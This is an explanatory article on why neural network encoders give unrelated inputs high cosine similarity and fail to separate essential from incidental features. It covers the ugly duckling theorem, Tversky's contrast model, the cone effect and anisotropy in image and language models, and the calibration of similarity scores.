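# Why deep neural networks find similarity between unrelated inputs and fail to separate essential from incidental features

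## What does it mean for a network to find two inputs similar?

A deep neural network is a computer program that passes an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a sound recording, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training on examples sets the constants in that arithmetic. These networks are used to name the animal in a picture, search a police gallery for a face, retrieve documents that resemble a query and mark suspicious spots on medical scans. In most of these tasks, the network works by comparing lists of numbers, and the comparison can go wrong in two ways that users notice. Unrelated inputs can be rated as similar, or inputs can be rated as similar because of something irrelevant to the task, such as grass behind both animals.

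A network can find unrelated inputs similar for three separate reasons. The lists of numbers it uses to represent inputs have a geometry that can raise the similarity score of any pair. Networks also discard information, so inputs that a person would never confuse can end up with the same list. And training rewards any feature that helps predict the right answer on the training examples, including the background of a photo. People often treat these causes as one, partly because the word "similar" applies to all three.

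### Embeddings and cosine similarity

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. This vector is the input's embedding. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and usually no single number represents anything a person could name. As a simplified example, a toy encoder might produce only four numbers, each representing something we can name.

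| Photo | Cow shape | Camel shape | Grass | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cow on grass | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B: cow on sand | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C: camel on grass | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| D: camel on sand | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is √13 for every photo in the table. Photos A and B have a dot product of 2 × 2 = 4, so their cosine similarity is 4/13, or 0.31. Photos A and C have a dot product of 3 × 3 = 9 and a similarity of 0.69. Photos A and D have a similarity of 0. The scale runs from 1, for vectors that point the same way, through 0 for a right angle, to −1 for opposite directions.

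This encoder places a cow on grass closer to a camel than to another cow. The arithmetic is correct. The scores are 0.31 and 0.69 because the encoder uses 3s for the ground and 2s for the animals, and swapping the 2s and 3s would swap the scores. When we say that a network "finds" two inputs similar, we mean that a similarity score like this is high. We are not claiming anything about what, if anything, the network perceives.

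### A classifier is also a comparison

Classifiers, networks that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, typically compare vectors too. The last layer of a typical image classifier holds one vector per class. The network takes the dot product of the photo's embedding with each class vector, usually adds a constant for each class, and outputs the class with the largest total. If the class vectors have equal length and the constants are equal, this is the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the embedding. The comparison is explicit in CLIP, a vision-language model (a model trained on images together with text), whose class vectors can be the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a cow".

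Suppose training on cows in pastures and camels in deserts gave the toy network the vector (1, 0, 1, 0) for "cow" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "camel". Photo A scores 5 for cow and 0 for camel. Photo B, the cow on sand, scores 2 for cow because of the cow's shape and 3 for camel because of the sand, so the network outputs "camel". Most classifiers convert the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. For photo B, this gives camel 73%.

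A photo of a teapot might have the embedding (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2). It scores 0.5 for cow and 0.3 for camel, so the output is "cow", at 55%. The network has no vector for "neither", so its output is always one of the classes, and the percentages add up to 100 for any input. Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 50.5 and 50.3 would give the same 55%. The percentage therefore measures how well the input fits one class compared with the others, and is a poor guide to whether it fits any of them.

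Search systems compare an input with stored inputs instead of with classes, and they can use the scores in two ways. A ranking lists the candidates from highest score to lowest, so it always has a top entry, even when the right candidate is missing from the collection. A threshold accepts every candidate whose score exceeds a fixed value, and may accept none or thousands. With photo A as the query, the ranking is C, B, D. A threshold of 0.5 accepts only C, 0.2 accepts B and C, and 0.8 accepts nothing.

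Rankings and thresholds also fail under different conditions. If every score rose by 0.3, the ranking would stay the same, but B would now pass a threshold of 0.5. The claim that a system "gave a high similarity" to two unrelated things is therefore unclear unless we know which of these procedures the system used, because a high score can still be the lowest in the list.

### The ugly duckling theorem

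The toy encoder's odd result came from unequal weights, but dropping the weights and counting shared properties doesn't fix the problem. By that count, an ugly duckling and a swan are exactly as similar as two swans. This result is the ugly duckling theorem, which the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s and named after Hans Christian Andersen's story. *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, by the philosopher Ben Blumson, gives a careful modern account of the argument.

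If every subset of n distinct objects defines a property, which the objects in the subset have and the others lack, then there are 2^n properties. The theorem is that any two of the objects share exactly 2^(n−2) of them.

To prove this, call the two objects a and b. A property they share is a subset that contains both. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be either in or out of such a subset, so there are 2^(n−2) shared properties, whichever two objects a and b are. By the same reasoning, there are 2^(n−2) properties that a has and b lacks, and as many that b has and a lacks. For illustration, Blumson measures the degree of resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two objects has. By this measure, every pair of different objects scores exactly one third.

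We can check this by hand for n = 3, using two swans, S and T, and a duckling, D. The eight properties are the empty set, {S}, {T}, {D}, {S, T}, {S, D}, {T, D} and {S, T, D}. The swans share {S, T} and {S, T, D}. Swan S and the duckling share {S, D} and {S, T, D}. Each pair shares two properties, which matches 2^(3−2) = 2.

Some groupings that may seem artificial, like {S, D}, are meaningful properties. The four photos in the table yield 16 properties, and any two photos share four of them. Photos A (a cow on grass) and D (a camel on sand) have nothing in common in the table, yet the set {A, D} is the property of showing an animal on its usual ground, which a zoologist might well care about. Networks build their features by combining simpler ones layer by layer, so they can readily form a combination like this.

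Philosophers have tried to avoid this result by counting fewer properties, but Blumson shows that this can easily fail. If only properties that something actually has count, every pair still scores one third. If only complete descriptions count, no two different things share any, so every pair scores zero. David Armstrong's influential theory allows properties joined by "and" but none formed with "or" or "not", and Blumson argues that it also gives every pair a score of zero. He proposes keeping the properties and weighting them by importance. The logician W. V. Quine (1969) had already pointed out that defining similarity by shared properties leaves the unpromising task of deciding what counts as a property.

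The theorem assumes that all properties count equally, which is not true in any trained network, so a network need not score all pairs alike. High scores for unrelated inputs therefore need another explanation, and the theorem is not evidence for any of the three causes. It does rule out a neutral measure of similarity. An encoder that separates swans from ducklings does so because its weights make some properties count more than others, and those weights come from its design and training.

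### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman was more sceptical. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of a 1972 essay, makes the same count of shared properties but doubts that weighting them by importance can give similarity a firm basis, because importance depends on the situation and on who is comparing. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the owner about their destination. In another example, one glass holds water, a second holds hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water dyed bright red. The first two look alike because both liquids are colourless, but to someone who is thirsty it matters more that the first and third both contain water. An encoder that responded only to appearance would place the acid close to the plain water.

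Similarity, like motion, needs a frame of reference. But Goodman thinks similarity has a further problem, because once someone has named the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "Photos A and C are similar in showing grass" just means "photos A and C both show grass". Likewise, a network's similarity score of 0.69 is uninformative until one knows which features produced it. One can read these off the table for the toy encoder, but for a real encoder researchers have to alter one feature of the input at a time and measure how the score changes.

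Goodman applies the same point to prediction. If a few measurements are plotted on a graph, any next point will lie on some curve through all the earlier ones, so any future will resemble the past in some way. His best-known illustration is the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations fit both predicates equally well. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, proved a more general theorem that covers both the grue emerald and the ugly duckling. Training data can be ambiguous in the same way. If every cow in the training photos stands on grass, "has the shape of a cow" and "has grass in it" fit the labels equally well, and the photos alone do not determine which the network will use.

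Psychologists needed something more workable. Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, treated each object as a set of features and proposed what he called the contrast model:

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

Here A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b. A ∩ B contains the features that both have, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights that can change with the task. Shared features raise the similarity and distinctive ones lower it.

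Tversky tried the model on 12 vehicles, from bus to sled. One group of 48 people rated the similarity of all 66 pairs, and another group of 40 listed the features of each vehicle. The number of shared features correlated with the ratings at 0.68. When Tversky gave more weight to features that many people had mentioned, and less to those that many vehicles share, the correlation rose to 0.84. Equal counting did fairly well despite the ugly duckling theorem because the people who wrote the lists had already done most of the selecting. Their 324 features were a tiny and very biased sample of what is true of the vehicles, and Tversky describes such a list as the product of an earlier process of extraction.

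He also showed that the weights depend on which other options are present. When one group was asked which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland for another group, 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. People naturally group Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden, but they group Norway with Sweden, which leaves Austria with Hungary. The shift in this example was much larger than the average over all 20 such sets, which was only 9 percentage points but still statistically significant.

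The cosine of two fixed embeddings cannot shift like this, because the calculation does not include a third candidate. Tversky's paper argued against models that treat objects as points in space and similarity as closeness, which include embeddings compared by cosine. People rated North Korea as more similar to China than China to North Korea, whereas a cosine is the same in both directions. His other example, which he took from William James, is a stronger objection. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because of geography, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

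That pattern is impossible with cosine similarity once the two scores are high enough. Two cosine similarities of 0.9 correspond to two angles of about 26 degrees, so the angle between Jamaica and Russia could be at most about 52 degrees, and their score would be at least 0.62. If both scores are below about 0.71, the third can be zero, so an encoder can avoid the problem by giving lower scores. Still, two unrelated things can get a substantial score purely because of geometry, when a third thing resembles each of them for a different reason.

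*On the similarity of features* criticizes the contrast model in turn, arguing that people pick out features by judging similarity, so nobody can define them in advance and independently of context. In the toy table, for example, an entry for "cow shape" already depends on judging that this outline is like the outlines of other cows.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, accept much of Goodman's case, including the claim that any two things share an arbitrary number of properties, but argue that the respects in which things are compared are far from arbitrary. Context fixes some of them. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou that they cite, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the context was pets than when they had no context. Their main claim is that the process of comparing also fixes respects, in regular ways that psychologists can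 study. Novices sort physics problems by surface features, while experts sort them by underlying principles. When told that a cloud is like a sponge, a typical five-year-old explains that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult explains that both hold water and give it back later. *The role of similarity in categorization* takes a similarly moderate position, arguing that similarity can be constrained enough to at least partly explain many categories.

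This position seems better, and it also applies to networks, with one large difference. An experimenter can change the respects in which a person compares things by asking them to think of pets. An ordinary image encoder takes only the image as input, so training fixes the respects it uses for every later comparison, whatever the user has in mind.

### Essential and incidental features

In philosophy, an essential property is one that an object must have, and an accidental property is one that it could lack. That distinction is hard to apply to a photograph, so a definition relative to a task works better here. An essential feature is a property that determines the right answer for a stated task. An incidental feature may accompany the right answer but does not determine it. In a photo of a cow on grass, the cow's shape is essential and the grass is incidental if the task is to name the animal.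 If the task is to label the scene as "pasture" or "desert", the grass is essential and the cow is incidental, even though the photo and its embedding are the same.

Šekrst and Skansi (2022) reach a compatible view from philosophy in *Machine learning and essentialism*. In supervised learning, people supply the right answer for each training example, and the paper locates the "essences" in those answers and not in the data, which makes them human products. It also warns against drawing metaphysical conclusions from a network's success. So we can call a network's use of the background a mistake only after naming the task. Incidental features can be useful evidence, since a blurred brown shape on grass probably is a cow. They can mislead a network when their link to the label is a spurious correlation, one that holds in the training data but can fail in use. A decision rule that relies on a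 spurious correlation is called a shortcut, and such a rule produced the "camel" output for photo B.

The definition makes it possible to split a similarity score. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry of the embedding, so for a given task one can group the terms:

score = share from essential features + share from incidental features

When the task is to name the animal, the 0.69 between photos A and C comes entirely from the incidental share, and the 0.31 between A and B entirely from the essential share. For scene recognition, the two shares swap roles. Photos A and B show the same animal, and their score would be 1 if the entries for grass and sand were all zero. Because the ground doesn't match, it adds nothing to the dot product, but it lengthens both vectors, which lowers the score to 0.31. Incidental features can therefore lower the score of a matching pair as well as raise the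 score of a mismatched one.

In a real encoder, each entry usually mixes several features, so nobody can read the two shares directly from the entries. Experimenters estimate them by changing the input, for example by pasting the same animal onto a new background.

Overall accuracy can be high despite this problem when most test examples follow the spurious correlation. Suppose a test set has 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. A network that correctly labels 441 of each large group, 20 of the cows on sand and 25 of the camels on grass has an overall accuracy of 92.7%, but its accuracy on cows on sand is only 40%. This is its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of label and incidental feature where it does worst. To measure this, someone must think of the incidental feature beforehand and label the test photos for it. The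 worst group is also often small, and with 50 photos, chance alone can easily move the 40% by seven points either way.

### Three senses of "finding similarity"

The statement that a network finds two inputs similar can report three quite different events, which call for different checks.

Unrelated inputs may get a high similarity score. If every embedding from the toy encoder had a fifth entry of 10, photos A and D, which share neither animal nor ground, would score 100/113, or 0.88. This is a crude version of the cone effect, in which all of an encoder's embeddings point in a narrow range of directions. Comparing the score with those of randomly chosen pairs can reveal the effect. This comparison should come before any attempt to split the score, because the shared constant would otherwise be counted in the incidental share and mistaken for a feature.

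A network may instead give different inputs the same representation. If the encoder dropped its entries for cow shape and camel shape, photos A and C would both become (3, 0), their similarity score would be exactly 1, and no later layer could distinguish them. Users want a network that names animals to ignore changes of background. Excessive invariance, however, is the failure to react to changes that alter the right answer. To detect it, researchers look for inputs that differ in an essential feature but get the same embedding or output.

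A high similarity score may also come from a real match on an incidental feature, as in the 0.69 between the cow on grass and the camel on grass. Both photos contain grass, but that is useless for naming the animal. This can be checked by changing only the background and seeing whether the network's answer changes. One pair of inputs can involve more than one of these events, but a remedy for one does not fix the others. For example, subtracting the score of an average pair may correct for a badly set threshold, but the classifier will still label the cow on sand a camel.

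## Why do unrelated inputs receive high similarity scores?

Trained encoders usually give unrelated inputs cosine similarities far above zero because of the cone effect, the crowding of embeddings into a narrow range of directions. If the embeddings were spread evenly over all directions, the cosines of unrelated pairs would typically be about 1/√d in size, where d is the number of dimensions. With 512 dimensions, nearly all would fall between −0.1 and 0.1. The cone effect can raise scores even when the inputs share no features and the encoder has discarded no information.

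### The cone in trained and untrained networks

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photos and their captions from a standard collection using three encoders: ResNet-18 (an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photos) and CLIP's image and text encoders. For each encoder, they computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings, about 12.5 million pairs.

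| Encoder | Average cosine | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| CLIP text encoder | 0.51 | 0.01 |

No pair scored below zero. The content that everyday photos share, such as people and furniture, is unlikely to explain these averages. The effect persisted when the inputs were random noise, and it was stronger in networks that had never been trained. A ResNet with random weights gave an average cosine of 0.99.

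Liang and colleagues also calculate that an average cosine of 0.56 confines the embeddings to less than 1/2^512 of the surface of a 512-dimensional sphere. In so many dimensions, almost any restriction leaves a minute fraction of the surface, so this confinement is less damaging than it sounds. It is more helpful to think of the embeddings as sharing one direction. An average cosine of 0.56 then means that 56% of each embedding's squared length lies along that direction, and the other 44% can vary from input to input.

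### How a random layer raises the score

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Liang and colleagues stacked random layers with 512 outputs each and fed them random vectors. The average cosine hardly rose with depth when the layers had no nonlinear function, but it rose quickly when they had one. With the sigmoid function, which maps every number to between 0 and 1, it reached 0.99 after two layers.

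They also proved a theorem about ReLU. Take two fixed vectors u and v, with u being r times as long as v, and a layer whose weights and biases are random normal numbers with mean zero and variance 1/(number of outputs). If

cos(u, v) < 2/(r + 1/r),

then the layer raises the cosine, with a probability that approaches 1 as the layer gets wider. For vectors of equal length the limit is 1, so the theorem covers every pair that does not already point the same way. If one vector is twice as long as the other, the limit drops to 0.8. The condition is there because the biases shift both outputs by the same amount, which turns the shorter vector more and can pull a nearly parallel pair slightly apart.

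Without biases, a very wide layer follows an exact formula, which *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Jakub and Nica, 2023) credits to Cho and Saul (2009). To derive it, let the inputs u and v have length 1 and an angle t between them. Each output has its own random weight vector w. The output equals w·u for the first input and w·v for the second, or zero if that product is negative. Only the part of w in the plane of u and v affects these products. That part has length R and a random direction, at angle a from u. If each weight has variance 1, R² averages 2.

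Before the ReLU, the two results are R cos a and R cos(a − t). Both are positive only when a lies between t − π/2 and π/2, and everywhere else the product of the two outputs is zero. Averaging the product over all directions gives

(2/2π) ∫ cos a · cos(a − t) da = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/(2π),

where the integral runs from t − π/2 to π/2. For two identical inputs, t is zero and the average is 1/2, which is therefore the average squared output for a single input. Dividing by it turns the product into a cosine, so the new angle t′ satisfies

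cos t′ = (sin t + (π − t) cos t)/π.

For two inputs at a right angle, this gives a similarity of 1/π, or about 0.32. Without the ReLU, the products of w·u and w·v would be negative as often as positive and would cancel. With the ReLU, no output is negative, so the products can't cancel. All output vectors therefore share a component in the same all-positive direction, and the next layer passes this component on.

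Applying the formula repeatedly to the right-angled pair gives cosines of 0, 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 over the first four layers, and 0.87 after ten. Once the angle is small, the formula reduces to t′ ≈ t − t²/(3π), and the angle after L layers is roughly 3π/L. Since 1 − cos t is about t²/2, the remaining gap between the cosine and 1 is about

9π²/(2L²).

*On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau, 2019) proves this result for infinitely wide ReLU layers with no biases and a weight variance of 2/(number of inputs), which keeps the vectors' lengths constant. For 100 layers the gap is about 0.004. The formula is accurate only for deep networks. At ten layers it gives 0.44, but the exact recursion gives 0.13.

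The architecture affects how fast this happens. Hayou and colleagues show that simple skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, change the constant but not the 1/L² rate. With smooth alternatives to ReLU and suitable weight and bias variances, the gap shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/L.

Real layers also have a finite width n, and random fluctuations between layers shrink the angle further, by a factor of about e^(−1/n) per layer according to Jakub and Nica. At a width of 256, the angle after 100 layers is 68% of what it would otherwise be. Their full formula closely matched simulations of 5,000 random networks of that width. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026) reports that a random network of width 64 shrinks the distance between two inputs 14-fold over a hundred layers, at a setting that infinite-width theory places on the border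 between shrinking and growing. It notes that its tests left out skip connections and normalisation layers, which ReLU networks rely on in practice to rescale the numbers between layers. All three encoders in the table above contain normalisation layers and still show the cone effect. However, the formulas cannot predict the score a particular trained encoder will give.

A network may also be harder to train if its representations start in a narrow cone. Jakub and Nica trained 45 network designs ten times each on three small image datasets. Designs with a smaller predicted angle between representations before training tended to reach lower test accuracy. Each run passed over the training data only once, so the lower accuracy could reflect slower learning rather than a lasting limit.

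### What training changes

Training has to separate embeddings that need different answers, which fits with the drop in similarity from 0.99 in the untrained ResNet to 0.56 in the trained one. But it puts little pressure on the network to completely remove the component that all embeddings share. That component adds the same amount to a given class's score for every input, and the classifier's bias term for that class can cancel it.

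Contrastive training adjusts cosines directly. Given N photos and their N captions, CLIP's training raises the cosines of the N true pairs and lowers those of the N² − N false ones. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) reports that Wang and Isola proved that, in the limit, such training favours embeddings that are close for matching pairs and evenly spread over the sphere overall. An encoder that reached this limit would have no cone, but CLIP, with average cosines of about 0.5, is far from it.

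*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) explains why contrastive training can leave parts of an image embedding unchanged. Each training update to an image embedding is a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings. If an entry has the same value in every text embedding, those differences are zero in that entry, so training never changes that entry in the image embedding. Many directions are constant in this way at the start of training, since in an untrained CLIP about 25 of the 512 directions accounted for 99% of the variation among image embeddings.

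Liang and colleagues found that 25 random initialisations of the same network produced embeddings in 25 distinct cones, even on the same data. The gap between image and text embeddings therefore does not require any difference between pictures and text. The two encoders start in different cones and stay apart. After training, the offset between the embeddings of photos and their captions had an average length of 0.83 and barely varied.

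A low temperature in contrastive training can also leave unrelated inputs with high similarity scores. The temperature is the number by which training divides the cosines before applying the softmax function. E5, a family of text encoders, uses 0.01. If the right partner's cosine is 0.1 higher than a wrong one's, dividing by 0.01 turns that difference into 10, which softmax converts into odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the right partner. Training can therefore separate right partners from wrong ones even if every cosine stays between, for example, 0.7 and 1. Tacheny found that one E5 encoder gave 82.6% of the sentence pairs in a standard test set a cosine of at least 0.8, while people rated only 24.5% of the pairs at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

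### Language models

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an embedding for each token at every layer. In 2019 Kawin Ethayarajh measured the anisotropy of several models, meaning the average cosine between randomly chosen words. In the final layer of GPT-2, almost any two words had a cosine close to 1. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) recount in *All Bark and No Bite* that in the later layers of these models, two random words were nearly as similar as two uses of the same word.

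A cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate how much each entry contributed. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles and ran them through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models with 768 entries per embedding. In two layers of XLNet, one entry contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, that entry averaged 180, while the others averaged −0.08. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older systems that give each word one fixed embedding, had no dominant entry and average cosines of only 0.10 to 0.13.

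A dominant entry whose value is large but nearly constant raises all the similarity scores by about the same amount. If its value swings widely from token to token, it also determines which pairs score highest. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this second effect by deleting the dominant entries and checking how well cosines computed from the remaining entries predicted the original ones. In the final layer of XLNet, deleting one entry out of 768 left cosines that explained only 3% of the variance in the originals. In the eleventh layer of GPT-2, the new cosines explained 97% of the variance after one entry was deleted, but only 35% after three were. So a few entries also largely determined the ranking of pairs in these layers.

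When the experimenters set single entries to zero and measured how much the models' predicted words changed, the largest changes generally came from entries other than those. Standardising the embeddings (subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity.

Word frequency may add to the cone, but a cone can form without it. Training a model to predict words repeatedly pushes the embeddings of rare words in the same direction, which could pull the whole set off centre. This was a popular explanation for the cone. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023) tested models that read characters or bytes, which should be much less affected by word frequency. All of them were still clearly anisotropic in at least one layer. In the three speech models it tested, every layer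 had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.2.

Some image networks had average cosines near zero, including most of the convolutional networks, the older design to which ResNet belongs. The higher figure of 0.56 for ResNet-18 comes from its final embedding, which averages over all positions in the image, whereas Godey and colleagues compared whole feature maps position by position. Averaging removes local detail and keeps whatever is common, so it probably raises the cosine.

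Newer designs can give unrelated inputs even higher similarity scores. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) studied Mamba-130M, a language model that reads text by updating a running internal state. Over 1,000 sampled pairs of sentences, the average cosine similarity between these states was 0.9999. For a sentence about a cat and one about quantum entanglement, the first eight numbers in the two states differed only in the third or fourth decimal place. A small classifier trained on the states to detect ungrammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class.

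The paper's conclusion that the states were effectively constant seems too strong. In its own results, a classifier using the same kind of state told positive from negative reviews with 79% accuracy, so the tiny differences did carry information. Inputs that have identical representations are a separate problem. For another embedding, the average of Mamba's outputs over the sentence, the paper reports a mean cosine of 0.9966 on one set of sentences and 0.453 on another, and these figures are also hard to reconcile.

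Wagh and Singh used RoBERTa for comparison and found that its averaged embeddings had a mean cosine similarity of 0.98. Ranking sentence pairs by cosine similarity still agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a Spearman correlation of 0.65 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). An encoder can therefore give almost every pair a very high score and still order the pairs usefully.

### Does a common offset matter?

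In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) argue that average cosine is a flawed measure of how evenly embeddings are spread. It approaches 1 whenever the centre of the embeddings lies far from the origin, and it is 0 when the centre is at the origin, however the embeddings are spread around it. The arithmetic supports their argument. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the average cosine over all pairs, counting each embedding with itself, equals the squared length of the average embedding, so it measures only the common offset.

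A cloud of embeddings is isotropic if its variance is equal in all directions. "Stable Anisotropic Regularization" presents a way to raise or lower isotropy during training. In tests on three language models and nine tasks, lowering it improved performance in most cases, so crowding in the sense of unequal variance is not always a defect.

The effect of a pure offset on the scores is easy to work out. Suppose every embedding consists of the same shared direction, with weight √m, plus an individual part at right angles to it, with weight √(1 − m). If c is the cosine between the individual parts of two embeddings, then

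cos = m + (1 − m)c.

| Average cosine m | Unrelated pair (c = 0) | Related pair (c = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The related pair scores higher in every row, so the offset doesn't change the ranking. *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* (Herman, 2026) proves the same for exact search under this model. But the offset does change which pairs pass a fixed threshold. Someone who chose a threshold of 0.5 for an encoder with no offset, then switched to one with m = 0.56, would accept the unrelated pair at 0.56, along with every other pair whose c is above −0.14. To keep the old behaviour, they would have to raise the threshold to 0.78.

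The objection is therefore right about rankings, as long as all embeddings lean towards the shared direction equally. If they don't, embeddings close to the centre of the cone can outrank better matches. For example, suppose the shared direction makes up 56% of the squared length of a query, 90% of an unrelated candidate and 30% of a related one with c = 0.3. The unrelated candidate scores √(0.56 × 0.90) = 0.71. The related one scores √(0.56 × 0.30) + 0.3 × √(0.44 × 0.70) = 0.58, so it ranks lower.

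Even a uniform offset can harm search in large collections. To save time, search systems often use an approximate index, which groups embeddings in advance and examines only some of them. Crowded embeddings can fall into the same groups, and the index then fails to distinguish them. With one encoder and one kind of index, Herman found that the index's candidates included only 14% of the top ten results from exact search. Subtracting the average embedding beforehand raised this to 47%.

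Whitening, a stronger correction that rescales the embeddings to have equal variance in all directions, replaced 62% of the exact top ten results for another encoder. The new results are not necessarily worse, because Herman treats the encoder's original ranking as correct.

### Comparing ranks instead of cosines

If a few entries distort the ranking, a formula that limits their influence should do better than cosine. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity formulas on 19 text encoders and seven datasets of sentence pairs. The best predictor of whether another formula would outperform cosine was the share of total variance in the most variable entry.

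The best alternative improved the Spearman correlation with the correct labels by an average of only 0.001 on the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, and by 0.055 on the other nine. One formula, which ranks the entries within each embedding and correlates the two rankings, was enough to get most of the 0.055 gain. Under this formula, an entry of 180 counts only as the largest, no matter how far it is above the next one.

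Removing the dominant directions restored most of cosine similarity's lost accuracy on the crowded encoders and changed little on the others. Parupudi calls this consistent with the explanation but not a clean proof, because the removal also deletes anything else those directions encode.

Nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders were in the well-spread group, including two from the E5 family. This is compatible with the very high scores Tacheny found for a smaller E5 encoder, because Parupudi classified encoders by how variance is distributed around the centre, and embeddings can be well spread around a centre far from the origin. Such an encoder ranks pairs well while giving nearly all of them a high score, and replacing cosine with a rank-based formula would gain almost nothing.

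### Calibrating the scores

For systems that accept or reject pairs, the usual remedy is to adjust the threshold or the scores. If the offset is uniform, the formula c = (cos − m)/(1 − m) corrects the scores, turning 0.78 back into 0.5. Real encoders don't follow the model exactly, so Tacheny fitted the correction to human judgements instead.

The test used six common text encoders and 1,379 sentence pairs with human similarity ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. Precision in the table is the share of accepted pairs that people rated at least 0.8. The last column gives precision after calibration with a simple S-shaped curve.

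| Encoder | Rank correlation with people | Pairs with cosine ≥ 0.8 | Precision at 0.8, raw | Precision at 0.8, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

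The encoder with the best ranking, e5-base, had almost the worst precision at a threshold of 0.8. When e5-base or gte-base gave pairs a cosine near 0.8, people rated those pairs about 0.2 on average. For the three encoders at the top of the table, the average human rating at that cosine was between 0.70 and 0.76. A developer who replaced all-mpnet with e5-base and kept the same threshold would get slightly better rankings but far more false matches.

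To calibrate an encoder, Tacheny fitted an increasing S-shaped curve from its cosines to the human ratings on 5,749 other pairs. Because the curve is increasing and the embeddings don't change, a search returns the same results in the same order, and the index doesn't have to be rebuilt. Two functions that were more flexible than the curve worked about as well, which suggests that most of the disagreement between encoders came from differences in scale.

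The calibrated scores match human ratings only for the kind of judgement used to fit them. On two other datasets, where people had rated sentences under different instructions, the scores no longer matched the human ratings, although the encoders remained comparable with one another. Calibration also cannot correct a wrong ranking, because it applies an increasing function, which preserves order. When Tacheny compared how encoders ranked two sentence pairs by similarity, any two encoders gave opposite rankings in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on the encoders, and calibration cannot show which ranking is right.

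## Can inputs that look nothing alike share one representation?

Calibration can correct a similarity score that is too high, but it cannot separate two inputs that have the same embedding. These inputs share an embedding because the encoder has discarded the information that distinguishes them, not because of the cone effect. Every practical image encoder discards most of its input, so such pairs must exist. Experiments have found some that a person would never confuse, although the clearest examples are artificial.

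### Why an encoder loses information

Many image encoders turn the 150,528 numbers in a picture (224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each) into an embedding of 768 numbers. A small change Δx to the image changes the embedding by approximately J·Δx, where J is a matrix of rates of change with 768 rows and 150,528 columns. Because J has only 768 rows, its null space, the set of changes it maps to zero, has at least 150,528 − 768 = 149,760 dimensions. A small change within the null space does not alter the embedding to first order. Any remaining effect shrinks with the square of the change, so a larger step in the same direction may still alter the embedding.

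Some different images must also have exactly the same embedding. If each colour value takes 8 bits and each entry of the embedding takes 32, there are 2^1,204,224 possible images but at most 2^24,576 possible embeddings, so on average at least 2^1,179,648 images share each embedding. Nearly all of these images look like television static, so the count does not prove that a photo of a cow ever has the same embedding as a photo of a camel.

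Recognition depends on discarding some information. Recognising an object means ignoring its pose and lighting, and recognising a word means ignoring who speaks it (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*). A network is excessively invariant when it ignores a change that alters the right answer.

### Class scores that leave out the object

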